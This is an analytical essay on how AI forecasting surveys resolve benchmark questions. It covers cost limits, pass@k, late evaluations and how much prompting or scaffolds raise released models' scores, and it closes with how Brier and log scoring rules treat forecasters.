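Because the budget applies to the cost per solved task, a system that spends $3,000 in total is over budget if it solves seven tasks and within budget if it solves eight. If it solves seven of the ten tasks for $3,000 but can also solve six for $1,500, its qualifying score is 60%, even though 70% is a correct measurement.

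The calculation ignores which tasks the system solved. If it solves the five cheapest tasks and the $5,000 one, people would charge $5,500 for those six, but the budget is still $2,000. The rule is therefore strict with AI systems that are good at tasks people charge a lot to do. Its advantage is that the organisers need only the number of solved tasks and the total bill.

The organisers had to make a similar adjustment before they had written these steps down. OpenAI announced o3 while the 2025 survey was open, with a FrontierMath score of over 25%, but the organisers weren't sure how much the run had cost. Binksmith and colleagues entered 24%, marked it as unconfirmed, and called it a best guess interpolated from cost estimates for o3 and for people. The adjustment was small compared with the gap between OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's own results for o3. The previous record was 2%, and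 even the adjusted figure was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement.

### When several attempts count

The surveys accept pass@k on one benchmark and refuse it on others, depending on what the people in the comparison group could see. In RE-Bench, a task might be to make a program run faster. A person can time each version and hand in the fastest one, so a script that keeps the best of many AI attempts has no information that people lack. The survey therefore accepted these results as the state of the art at the end of 2024:

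| Who did the tasks | Method | RE-Bench score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median human expert | 8 hours | 0.66 | $1,500 |
| Human experts | Best of 8 runs of 8 hours | 1.27 | $10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | Best of 128 attempts of 30 minutes | 0.61 | $1,300 |
| o1-preview | Best of 16 attempts of 2 hours | 0.60 | $600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | Best of 128 attempts of 30 minutes | 0.39 | $1,500 |

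The cost limit matters here because nothing else restricts the number of attempts. The newer Claude's 128 attempts were narrowly within the limit. The older version's result looks too expensive for its score, because a median expert reached 0.66 for the same $1,500.

The survey counts only pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified because engineers who fix a bug at work don't have the hidden tests used for scoring. A script that used those tests to pick the one good patch out of five would give the AI system help that people don't get. The 2026 text similarly excludes pass@k on FrontierMath because mathematicians normally have to settle on one answer.

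But a system may make as many attempts as the cost limit allows if it chooses the final answer itself. An OpenAI experiment shows how much this differs from choosing with the answer key. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function ranked them. The system could then submit ten, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed. The researchers allowed ten submissions because contestants can also try again, but they noted that the match wasn't exact because contestants see only preliminary test results during a contest.

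On one of these problems, nine of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the system's fourth submission passed. On another, seven were correct, but all ten submissions failed. A pass@1,162 score would count both problems as solved, even though the system submitted none of the correct programs for the second.

### Was o3's 71.7% a best-of-five score?

OpenAI also announced a score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it, saying it was the best of five attempts. The rule would exclude such a score, but OpenAI's own descriptions suggest that this one was not the best of five.

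The confusion probably comes from the phrase "5 tries". El-Kishky and colleagues write that every model got five tries to generate a candidate patch and that a task counted as failed if the model was unsuccessful five times. Read alone, this could well mean that one correct patch among the five was enough. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety and testing report on a smaller model, describes what appears to be the same procedure more precisely. The model got five tries to produce a valid patch, and "valid" meant only that the patch wasn't empty. OpenAI then averaged the success rate of all the valid patches and called the result pass@1.

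Suppose a model produces one empty patch and four real ones for a task, and one of the four passes the hidden tests. Best-of-five scoring gives the model a full point, while OpenAI's procedure ignores the empty patch and averages the other four, which gives a quarter of a point. Ignoring the empty patch raises the score slightly, from a fifth, but an engineer can see that a patch is empty without looking at the hidden tests.

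Neither document states how OpenAI obtained 71.7%. But El-Kishky and colleagues put their early version of o3 22.8 points above o1, and the system card gives o1 48%, so they were evidently describing the 71.7% result. Scores for the finished model are also consistent with 71.7% being an average over single attempts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* averages four tries per task and reports 71% for a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists 69.7% for o3 in one try and 83.6% in eight. If 71.7% had been the best of five tries, the early o3 would have been much weaker on single attempts than the model OpenAI released four months later. That is possible, but averaging is the simpler explanation.

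The score should therefore have met the survey's rule on multiple attempts, though its cost would still have needed checking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reports the survey's results and was written with its organisers, gives 71.7% as the record after o3's announcement. The organisers' refusal to accept that score didn't affect the final answer, because later models reached 80.9% by the end of 2025. It would have changed the answer to a question about whether any system had passed 70% by the end of 2024, since the best score they accepted for that December was 62%.

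### Models tested after the year ends

The 2026 rule also covers late tests, which the 2025 text didn't mention. If a company releases a model in 2026 and somebody evaluates it after the end of the year, the person settling the question "may include it at their discretion", provided they think the later test gave the model no unfair advantage. For example, the scaffolding used "should have been available within 2026".

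The clause covers cases where a strong model comes out in December and nobody has time to test it, as apparently happened with RE-Bench in 2025. It can also allow a test that someone could have run earlier but didn't. It excludes a model that a company finished in 2026 but didn't release until 2027, and it is meant to exclude a scaffold invented in 2027, even if the scaffold works well with a model from 2026.

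A clause like this would give a different answer from all the other rules for text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. Suppose again that the question closed on 30 April 2022 and barred worked examples. Reynolds and McDonell had published their prompt about splitting a problem into steps in February 2021, so the 72.2% that Kojima and colleagues later obtained with it could count. The 78.7% from "Let's think step by step" probably couldn't, because Kojima and colleagues didn't publish that prompt until May. The answer would be 72.2%, compared with a deadline score of 17.7%.

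Other cases are less clear. In February 2026 Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. It then re-tested key models, and their performance improved significantly, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If the 2025 survey had contained a late-testing clause, someone would have had to decide whether the new scores for 2025 models counted. The new scaffold dates from 2026, which is a reason to exclude them. But anybody could have set a higher token limit in 2025, so part of the improvement came from a method already available then. To measure that part, Epoch AI would have had to run the models again with only the token limit changed.

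The wording leaves some other matters to the judge. It sets no deadline for late tests, and it covers models released in 2026 without mentioning older ones. It also leaves open who must have had access to the scaffold. A company might have used one privately in December and published it in March. A question writer could settle this by requiring the scaffold to have been public by the closing date, but this would exclude much of what AI companies use for their own tests.

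### AI 2027's forecast of 85%

SWE-bench Verified also shows how much the choice of limits can affect a forecaster's record. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the benchmark by mid-2025, up from 72%. The prediction didn't mention cost or the number of attempts.

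The AI Futures Project later graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) took 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as the best actual score and called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. But in July 2025 a commenter on an online forum had listed higher scores, including 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 83.86% for codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further for software work. The commenter labelled both as results from several attempts. Someone else replied that the prediction was roughly right, though models still seemed slightly behind it.

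The developers' figures are real, but they chose among attempts in different ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives single-attempt scores of 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4. For its "high compute" scores, Anthropic sampled several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and had another model pick the best of the rest. None of these steps used the hidden tests, so Anthropic's system still submitted one patch per task. *Your Robot Dev Team* reports that codex-1 solved 72.1% of the tasks in one try and 83.8% in eight. The 83.8% figure used the hidden tests to pick a successful attempt from the eight.

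| Score counted | How the final patch was chosen | Score (%) | Share of the predicted 13-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | One attempt | 74.5 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4, high compute | By the system | 79.4 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high compute | By the system | 80.2 | 63% |
| codex-1, eight tries | By the hidden tests | 83.8 | 91% |

The forecast was too high on any of these figures, by anywhere from about one point to more than ten. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they wouldn't run on its computers. The commenter's 83.86% corresponds to solving 400 of the remaining 477. If codex-1 had also solved all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been 84.6%, still below the forecast.

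AI Digest's rule would exclude the eight-try score but could well allow Sonnet 4's 80.2% if it met the cost limit. Anthropic didn't say how many patches it sampled, but its prices give a rough idea of how many the limit would allow. Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so an attempt that reads a million tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $3.30. If an engineer would charge $50 for the fix, the system could make 15 attempts, not counting the cost of the model that picks the winner. Opus 4 was five times as expensive, so it could make only three. Sonnet 4's score probably met the limit, but only Anthropic could confirm it.

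The requirement of realistic deployment is harder to apply. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called Anthropic's presentation arguably misleading because the higher scores came from a version that users couldn't get. A customer could sample many patches and run the visible tests, but didn't have Anthropic's scoring model. The rule doesn't specify whether a realistic system must be available to the public. If public availability isn't required, 80.2% is the fairest figure for grading the forecast under these limits, and the forecast was about five points too high.

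The AI Futures Project chose a figure that made its own forecast look worse, so the grading wasn't self-serving. The grading also covered many other predictions, and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A later re-evaluation in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to about 70–90%.

Pooling the results of different models produces a larger gap of the same kind. Epoch AI found that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were solved by at least one of the models it had run, compared with the best system's 80.9% at the end of 2025. To score that 87%, a system would have to know which model's patch to submit for each task.

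### Estimated wages, falling prices and a named judge

The cost limit depends on how much it costs to pay people to do a benchmark's tasks, which nobody has measured for most benchmarks. RE-Bench is the exception, because METR paid skilled engineers to do its tasks. On human performance, the 2025 survey says only that a given professional would score below 100% on SWE-bench Verified, and that three Fields Medal winners and an Olympiad coach found the FrontierMath problems exceptionally hard. Neither statement is enough to work out the cost. For the hardest problems, the organisers would have to estimate how much more money people would need to solve something they had failed to solve.

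Even with good data, the budget depends on which people are hired. The survey puts the cost of a RE-Bench score of 1.27 at $10,000, based on the best of eight expert runs. But an expert at the 90th percentile reached 1.22 alone in eight hours. If such a person charged $3,000, twice the estimated fee for a median expert, the budget for a score of about 1.2 would be less than a third of the survey's figure. Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge that hiring stronger experts could be cheaper.

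These errors matter only for runs that come close to the limit, and most ordinary runs don't. Epoch AI allows a model one million tokens per FrontierMath problem. Writing all of them at Opus 4's price would cost $75, which is little compared with the cost of hours of a mathematician's time. The limit mainly restricts methods such as Greenblatt's, which collected thousands of programs for each puzzle.

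Such methods get cheaper, so one that is over the limit today can qualify later even if the model and prompts stay the same. In the ten-task example, the system that solved seven tasks for $3,000 was $600 over budget. If the price of computing fell by 20%, the same run would cost $2,400 and its 70% would count. This makes sense if the question is whether AI can do the work for a human wage, since the answer has changed, but it misleads readers who treat the score as a measure of the model's ability. The 2026 text doesn't specify which day's prices apply, which matters most for a model tested after the year ends. Including a price date in the question would settle this.

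The 2026 text gives the final say on the remaining decisions to Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote the 2025 survey and *AI 2027*. These decisions include how far to adjust a score if a model seems to have trained on the test problems. Lifland had also chosen the scoring method for the 2025 survey, so he promised to stay anonymous on its leaderboard. Colleagues competed openly, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th. There is no evidence of favouritism, and the benchmark answers came largely from published scores. But the mistake over o3's 71.7% shows that a well-informed judge can misread a source, so forecasters have to allow for such errors as well as for progress in AI.

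One such decision concerns FrontierMath Tier 4, where the 2026 question settles on a revised version if Epoch AI releases one of "comparable difficulty". Every model scored higher on Epoch AI's June revision, so Lifland has to decide whether it is an equally hard test with a better answer key or an easier test. In the spring, Manifold's traders gave a 16% chance to a final score of 80% or more. Claude Fable 5 then solved 38 of the revised version's 43 problems, or 88%. One more solved problem would raise the score to 90.7% and move the market's answer into its top bracket, so a single late test in January could decide which traders get paid.

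## How much released models' scores have risen, and how soon

The choice between these rules matters only if scores rise a lot after a model's release and forecasters can't predict by how much. People have raised scores by between half a point and about 40 points without changing a model's weights, sometimes within days of release and sometimes two years later.

### GPT-4 and Medprompt

The best-known case after step-by-step prompting is Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed to get better answers to medical exam questions from GPT-4. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe how it works:

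1. GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning on a set of practice questions. The program discards every question that GPT-4 gets wrong.
2. For each test question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. The most common answer counts.

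On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in the prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. The written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points, while the examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

The method also worked outside medicine. On MMLU, Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 89.1%, from a published 86.4%, and an extended version reached 90.10%, according to Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*. That was just above the 90.04% that Google had reported for its new Gemini Ultra model. The effort took Microsoft a couple of days. The extended version relied on GPT-4's confidence in each answer, which outside customers could not yet see. Microsoft published the result on 12 December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. If Steinhardt's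 2023 question had counted this result, his median forecast would have missed by 8.1 points instead of 4.4.

The nine-month figure is uncertain because the model's weights may have changed between the two scores. Microsoft's chart labels the model GPT-4-1106, a version that OpenAI released in November 2023, but the chart's starting figure of 86.4% is the score OpenAI had reported for the original GPT-4 in March. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) also names the November version as the model behind Medprompt. If the weights did change, Medprompt appeared within weeks of the model it used, and the newer model may account for part of the gain.

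The 2024 study contains a cleaner comparison because it tested the same version of GPT-4o with two prompting methods. GPT-4o scored about 88% on MedQA with a few examples in the prompt and about 92% with Medprompt. Medprompt raised the cost of the whole test from about $5 to about $50, or less than 4 cents extra per question.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Points on different tests are hard to compare, because four points near the top of one test may be harder to gain than ten in the middle of another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore convert each gain into the extra training that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a new method raises its score to p\*. If reaching p\* without the method would take training compute C′, the method's compute-equivalent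 gain is C′/C.

For example, Google trained PaLM models of several sizes on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to model size. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter version improved more from step-by-step examples than from growing to 540 billion parameters. The examples therefore helped about as much as multiplying training compute by 540/62, or roughly 9. Developers who quadrupled their training compute every year would need log 9 / log 4, or about 1.6 years, to get the same improvement from training alone.

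Most of the methods in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some more than a twentyfold one. The estimates run from 1, which means no gain, to more than 3,900 for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions. But that method and many of the others train the model further, so they don't apply to a question about fixed weights. These four need no further training:

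| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with the plain method |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26, depending on the test | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on GSM8K, more than 67 on one word puzzle, less on many tests | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
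| A million sampled programs instead of a thousand, with DeepMind's AlphaCode | More than 100 | About 1,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. On one question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took roughly ten times the training compute, raised the score on the same test by 15 points. Extrapolating from that, the gain from LATS is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400, but this relationship is based on only two models. An estimate can also be large because extra training compute hardly helps on that test. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that favor the methods they invent.

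### Two bots built on GPT-4o

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems forecast real events, such as elections and economic figures. In the first quarter of 2025, 45 bots competed on 424 questions. Metaculus entered several simple template bots, which gave different models the same prompt and usually the same news service. These bots provided a baseline for each model, so the organisers could estimate how much other people's scaffolds added.

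Wilson and Bash, who analysed the tournament for Metaculus, report that one bot stood out. Twsummerbot came 8th using GPT-4o for both its final forecasts and its supporting work, while the GPT-4o template came 44th. On a scale that compares each bot with the other entrants, twsummerbot averaged 5.5 per question (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.6) and the template averaged −5.5 (−9.6 to −1.5), so the intervals don't overlap. Twsummerbot let the model decide which tools to call, so it could have had better information as well as better reasoning.

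The template's record shows why rank is a poor measure of ability. It came 4th in the third quarter of 2024 and 17th in the fourth. It then fell to 44th, mainly because others entered stronger bots, although its knowledge was also increasingly out of date.

Most prize winners beat the template for their model by little, if at all, and the template built on OpenAI's o1 won the tournament. Wilson and Bash concluded that the choice of model mattered most. But few participants had used o1 because it was expensive, so Wilson and Bash couldn't tell how much a good scaffold would add to o1's score.

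Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament gave a better test, because by then most bot makers were using a leading model. The top five bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points per question above their plain counterparts. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was worth roughly six to twelve months of model progress, with a midpoint of about nine. This estimate covers only the best five entries, and some of their lead was probably luck.

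### Poetiq and ARC-AGI-2

The fastest large gain came from Poetiq, an AI company that builds software around other companies' models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Poetiq's software, which they call a refinement harness, raised this to 54% at about $31 per puzzle. This kind of system proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks it against the puzzle's examples and revises it based on the results.

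Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro's ARC scores had been out for about two days by then, as *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) already discusses them. ARC Prize then confirmed Poetiq's 54% score on 120 unpublished puzzles. The standard error with that many puzzles is about 4.5 points, so chance can't explain a 23-point gain.

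Poetiq also reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. It then tried OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and scored 75% without adjusting its system for the new model, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, because Poetiq seems to have used the public ones.

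### How soon the gains came

The table lists these cases with two from earlier: the original GPT-3 on arithmetic problems and GPT-4o on the first ARC puzzles. The months run from each model's release to the later score.

| Model | Benchmark | First score | Later score | Months | Method | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | MultiArith | 3.3% | 44.3% | About 24 | Eight worked solutions in the prompt | Not reported |
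| GPT-4 | MedQA | 81.4% | 90.2% | 8, or under 1 | Medprompt | Four more answers per question |
| GPT-4 | MMLU | 86.4% | 90.1% | 9, or about 1 | Extended Medprompt | Roughly 30 more answers per question |
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 50% | About 1 | Greenblatt's program search | About 8,000 programs |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | MedQA | About 88% | About 92% | 3 | Medprompt | Under $0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Metaculus questions | −5.5 points | 5.5 points | 8 to 10 | A scaffold that calls tools | Not reported |
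| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | Under 1 | Poetiq's refinement loop | About $30 |

Some of these pairs are better evidence than others. GPT-4's weights may have changed between its two scores, and the 9% and 50% for GPT-4o may come from different sets of ARC puzzles. In the GPT-3 row and the second and third GPT-4o rows, the same people measured or reported both scores together, so no already published score rose.

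A question that allowed new methods for a year after a model's release would have included every gain in the table except GPT-3's. But people stop working on old models. By the end of 2025, somebody with a good idea for the ARC puzzles would have tried it on Gemini 3 Pro rather than GPT-4o. The table may therefore show few gains after the first year because few people were still trying to improve the older models' scores.

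The table also includes only attempts that raised a score. Researchers usually don't publish a scaffold that gains nothing, so the table shows how large gains can get but not how often they occur. Measuring how often would require running many models under many scaffolds and reporting every result.

### What happens in routine comparisons

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also ran the same model in the same harness more than once, which few earlier studies had done. Earlier work had found that ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified could differ by as much as 6 points, so a 3-point gain from a single run may be due to chance.

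On the 45 hardest tasks, no harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of them in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On about 450 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

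Two models were exceptions to the average effect. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 8 to 9 points lower on the larger set with OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue answers that reached the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent.

Liu and Han also cite the study that comes closest to a direct test of later scaffolds on a fixed model. Researchers ran one model under 35 consecutive releases of the same scaffold. The score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. Routine scaffold updates are therefore weak grounds for expecting an old model's score to rise.

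These results are hard to reconcile with some of the larger differences in other studies. Zhang and colleagues cite swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can produce differences that large. Liu and Han describe a comparison in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter for the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Fixing such a fault raises the model's published score, so a question on the best-elicited score would count the increase.

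Small samples account for other differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on a customer-service test ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds. But each scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, once each, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only four tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. If a forecast question counts all tasks solved with at least one scaffold, the total can keep rising even when no single scaffold gets a higher score.

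### Whether the gains are shrinking

OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, so step-by-step prompts should help it less. Nori and his co-authors tested this in 2024 with o1-preview, an early version. With a plain question, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt, and it did better on eight of the nine medical tests for which they give both scores.

Parts of Medprompt had also stopped working. On MedQA, putting five examples in the prompt significantly lowered o1-preview's score. A more detailed description of the task helped only slightly. But taking a vote among several answers still raised the score on every test, and so did telling the model to spend longer on its reasoning.

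A high starting score explains some of the decline. Medprompt cut GPT-4's errors on MedQA from 18.6% to 9.8%, a gain of almost 9 points. A model that starts at 96% can't gain more than 4 points, and Nori and colleagues suspect that faulty questions keep the real limit below 100%. But that limit can't explain why the examples lowered scores. Davidson and colleagues had earlier found that step-by-step prompts helped newer models less, which hinted at a decline among models that didn't reason by default.

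One bot maker in the Metaculus tournament wrote about quitting after nine months of work because a one-line request to the newest model gave better forecasts than the bot did.

Other tests show no such decline. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran several models on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, using the same set of scaffolds for each. On the harder questions, one of Anthropic's Opus models scored 84% with its best scaffold and 56% with its worst. The gap between scaffolds on these questions grew as Anthropic's models got stronger.

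OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an even larger gap between its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. With the model at its low reasoning setting, ARC Prize measured 17.5% using the standard harness and 98.0% using OpenAI's own tools for long sessions. ARC Prize published both scores together, but the difference would have looked like a later gain if OpenAI had released the tools six months after the model.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had AI agents reuse data from published neuroscience experiments. Better prompts significantly raised the agents' scores, even with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A different harness did not significantly change Opus's scores and lowered GPT's.

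These results are consistent if the gains depend on what the plain setup lacks. Prompts that explain how to reason add little when a model already reasons by default, but the model can still lack a record of its earlier steps, a way to search for facts, or a way to test an answer before submitting it. A forecaster should therefore expect a smaller gain from a new prompt on a multiple-choice exam than from a new scaffold on a long task.

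### New ideas, more spending and fitting the test

A later score can be higher because of a better method, more computing, or tailoring the method to the benchmark. Only gains from the first two are good evidence of what the model can do on other tasks, and a question with a cost limit may exclude gains from more computing.

The clearest evidence for a better method is a higher score at the same cost or less. In the Medprompt study, GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA when medical experts had written the reasoning in its prompt's examples, and 86.9% when GPT-4 had written it. Both versions used five fixed examples and one answer per question. On ARC-AGI-3, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 with OpenAI's tools.

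Using more compute on an existing method often adds little to a model's score. When Microsoft raised the number of answers per MMLU question from 5 to 20, GPT-4's score rose by less than half a point. More attempts help much more if the system can check them. AlphaCode ran its programs on example tests and threw out the ones that failed, so generating a thousand times as many programs helped as much as more than a hundred times the training. A vote among answers to a multiple-choice question has no such check, and it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

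Poetiq's result came from both a new method and much more spending, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle of Gemini 3 Pro alone. Spending can't explain the whole gain, because Poetiq scored higher than Google's own high-effort version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, for less than half the price. Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle.

Researchers can check whether a method merely fits the test by trying it on questions they haven't seen. The Medprompt team set aside a fifth of each benchmark until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the team had not tuned the prompts to particular questions. On eight exams in other subjects, such as law and accounting, GPT-4 scored 7.3 points higher with Medprompt than when asked the questions plainly, about the same gain as in medicine.

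Metaculus, by contrast, got worse tournament results from a new prompt for GPT-4.1. It used an automatic search to find wording that brought the model's forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt beat the old one on that measure, but in a live tournament it earned 2.76 points per question and the old one earned 4.71. Some of the gain from the better prompt in the neuroscience study may also fail to carry over to new tasks, because the researchers revised the prompt after seeing how the agents failed.

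Poetiq's 54% came from unpublished puzzles, so its software didn't just contain the answers. But Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement harnesses they had seen as specific to one kind of task, so the gain may not carry over to other work. Gemini may also have been trained on ARC data. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Such training would help Gemini with or without Poetiq's software, and the possibility makes both scores less reliable signs of general ability.

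### Predicting a gain in advance

Some people expected such gains. In 2023 Steinhardt wrote that known improvements would probably raise GPT-4's score on MMLU, and five months later Microsoft reported 90.1%. Davidson and colleagues expected cheap enhancements to keep improving models, but left open how much several enhancements would add when combined. Both predictions look right so far, but neither specified how large the gains would be, so they can't show how accurately anyone can forecast a particular model's gain.

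Christiano estimated that about five extra months of work on the 2025 Olympiad problems would raise the chance of a gold medal by only about two percentage points. The developers succeeded during the contest, so his estimate was never tested.

Once a method exists, its effect on the next model is easier to predict. Poetiq's software added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score. Adding the same 23 points to GPT-5.2's 52.9% would have given a forecast of about 76%, and Poetiq reported 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% alone, so the forecast would have been about 61%, but Poetiq's result was close to the 54% it got with Gemini. Two cases are very little evidence, and the GPT-5.2 figures may come from different sets of puzzles, but the errors of one and seven points are smaller than the gains.

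Nobody outside Poetiq could have made that calculation before 20 November 2025. A forecaster who saw Gemini 3 Pro's 31% could have expected a loop like Greenblatt's or Berman's to help, since their earlier successes had added 20 to 40 points. But routine scaffold changes had mostly added nothing. A sensible forecast of the model's best later score would have put substantial probability on both no gain and a gain of 20 to 40 points.

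## How each rule pays forecasters

A prompting method discovered after a question closes can turn a good forecast into a bad one. How many points the forecaster loses depends on the scoring formula, and contests mostly use one of two formulas for yes-or-no questions.

Lower scores are better under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If p is the stated probability of a yes, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² when the answer is yes and p² when it is no. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the loss is −log₂ p for a yes and −log₂(1 − p) for a no. This loss is measured in bits, the unit Christiano used for the Olympiad bet.

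Two forecasters answer the question "Will GPT-4 reach 90% on MMLU?" Forecaster A gives it a 20% chance and forecaster B gives it a 70% chance. GPT-4 scored below 90% at release and just above it with the extended version of Medprompt, so the answer depends on which score counts.

| Score that settles the question | Answer | A's Brier loss | B's Brier loss | A's log loss (bits) | B's log loss (bits) |
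|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time score | No | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| Best-elicited score | Yes | 0.64 | 0.09 | 2.32 | 0.51 |

A beats B easily under the first rule and loses badly under the second, though neither changed a forecast. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the answer were yes, a forecaster who had said 1% would lose 0.98 on the Brier score, about one and a half times A's loss, but 6.6 bits on the logarithmic score, almost three times A's loss.

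Both formulas are proper scoring rules, and the algebra for the Brier score shows what that does and doesn't guarantee. If the true chance of a yes is q, the expected loss from stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) gives the same rule in a form that covers any number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, that form equals −2 times the Brier loss, so the two versions rank forecasters identically.

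But q is the chance of the event that the resolution criteria describe. A forecaster who misreads the criteria, and honestly states the chance r of some other event, loses an extra (r − q)² on average. A and B might agree about GPT-4, both giving it a 20% chance of reaching 90% at release and a 70% chance of getting there eventually. If they read the question differently, one of them loses an extra (0.7 − 0.2)², or 0.25, on average, which is as much as someone who always answers 50% loses on each question. Their scores would then differ only because one of them misread the question, so the difference wouldn't measure how well they understood GPT-4.

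Vague criteria also make honest forecasts hard to use. A forecaster with these beliefs who thinks the two readings equally likely should say 45%, but a reader can't tell whether the doubt is about the model or the wording.

### What a longer window does to the odds

Every score that counts in a one-year window also counts in a three-year window. So for a fixed model and threshold, a longer window for new methods can't lower the chance of a yes, unless someone discards a result.

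A simple model shows how fast it can rise. Let p₀ be the chance that the model passes at release, and let λ be the yearly rate at which people find methods good enough to lift it over the threshold. The chance of a yes within T years is

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−λT).

With a 20% chance at release and a rate of 0.5 a year, this gives about 51% after one year, 70% after two and 82% after three. So A and B would also give their two forecasts if they shared this model but A expected the release score to settle the question and B expected a two-year window.

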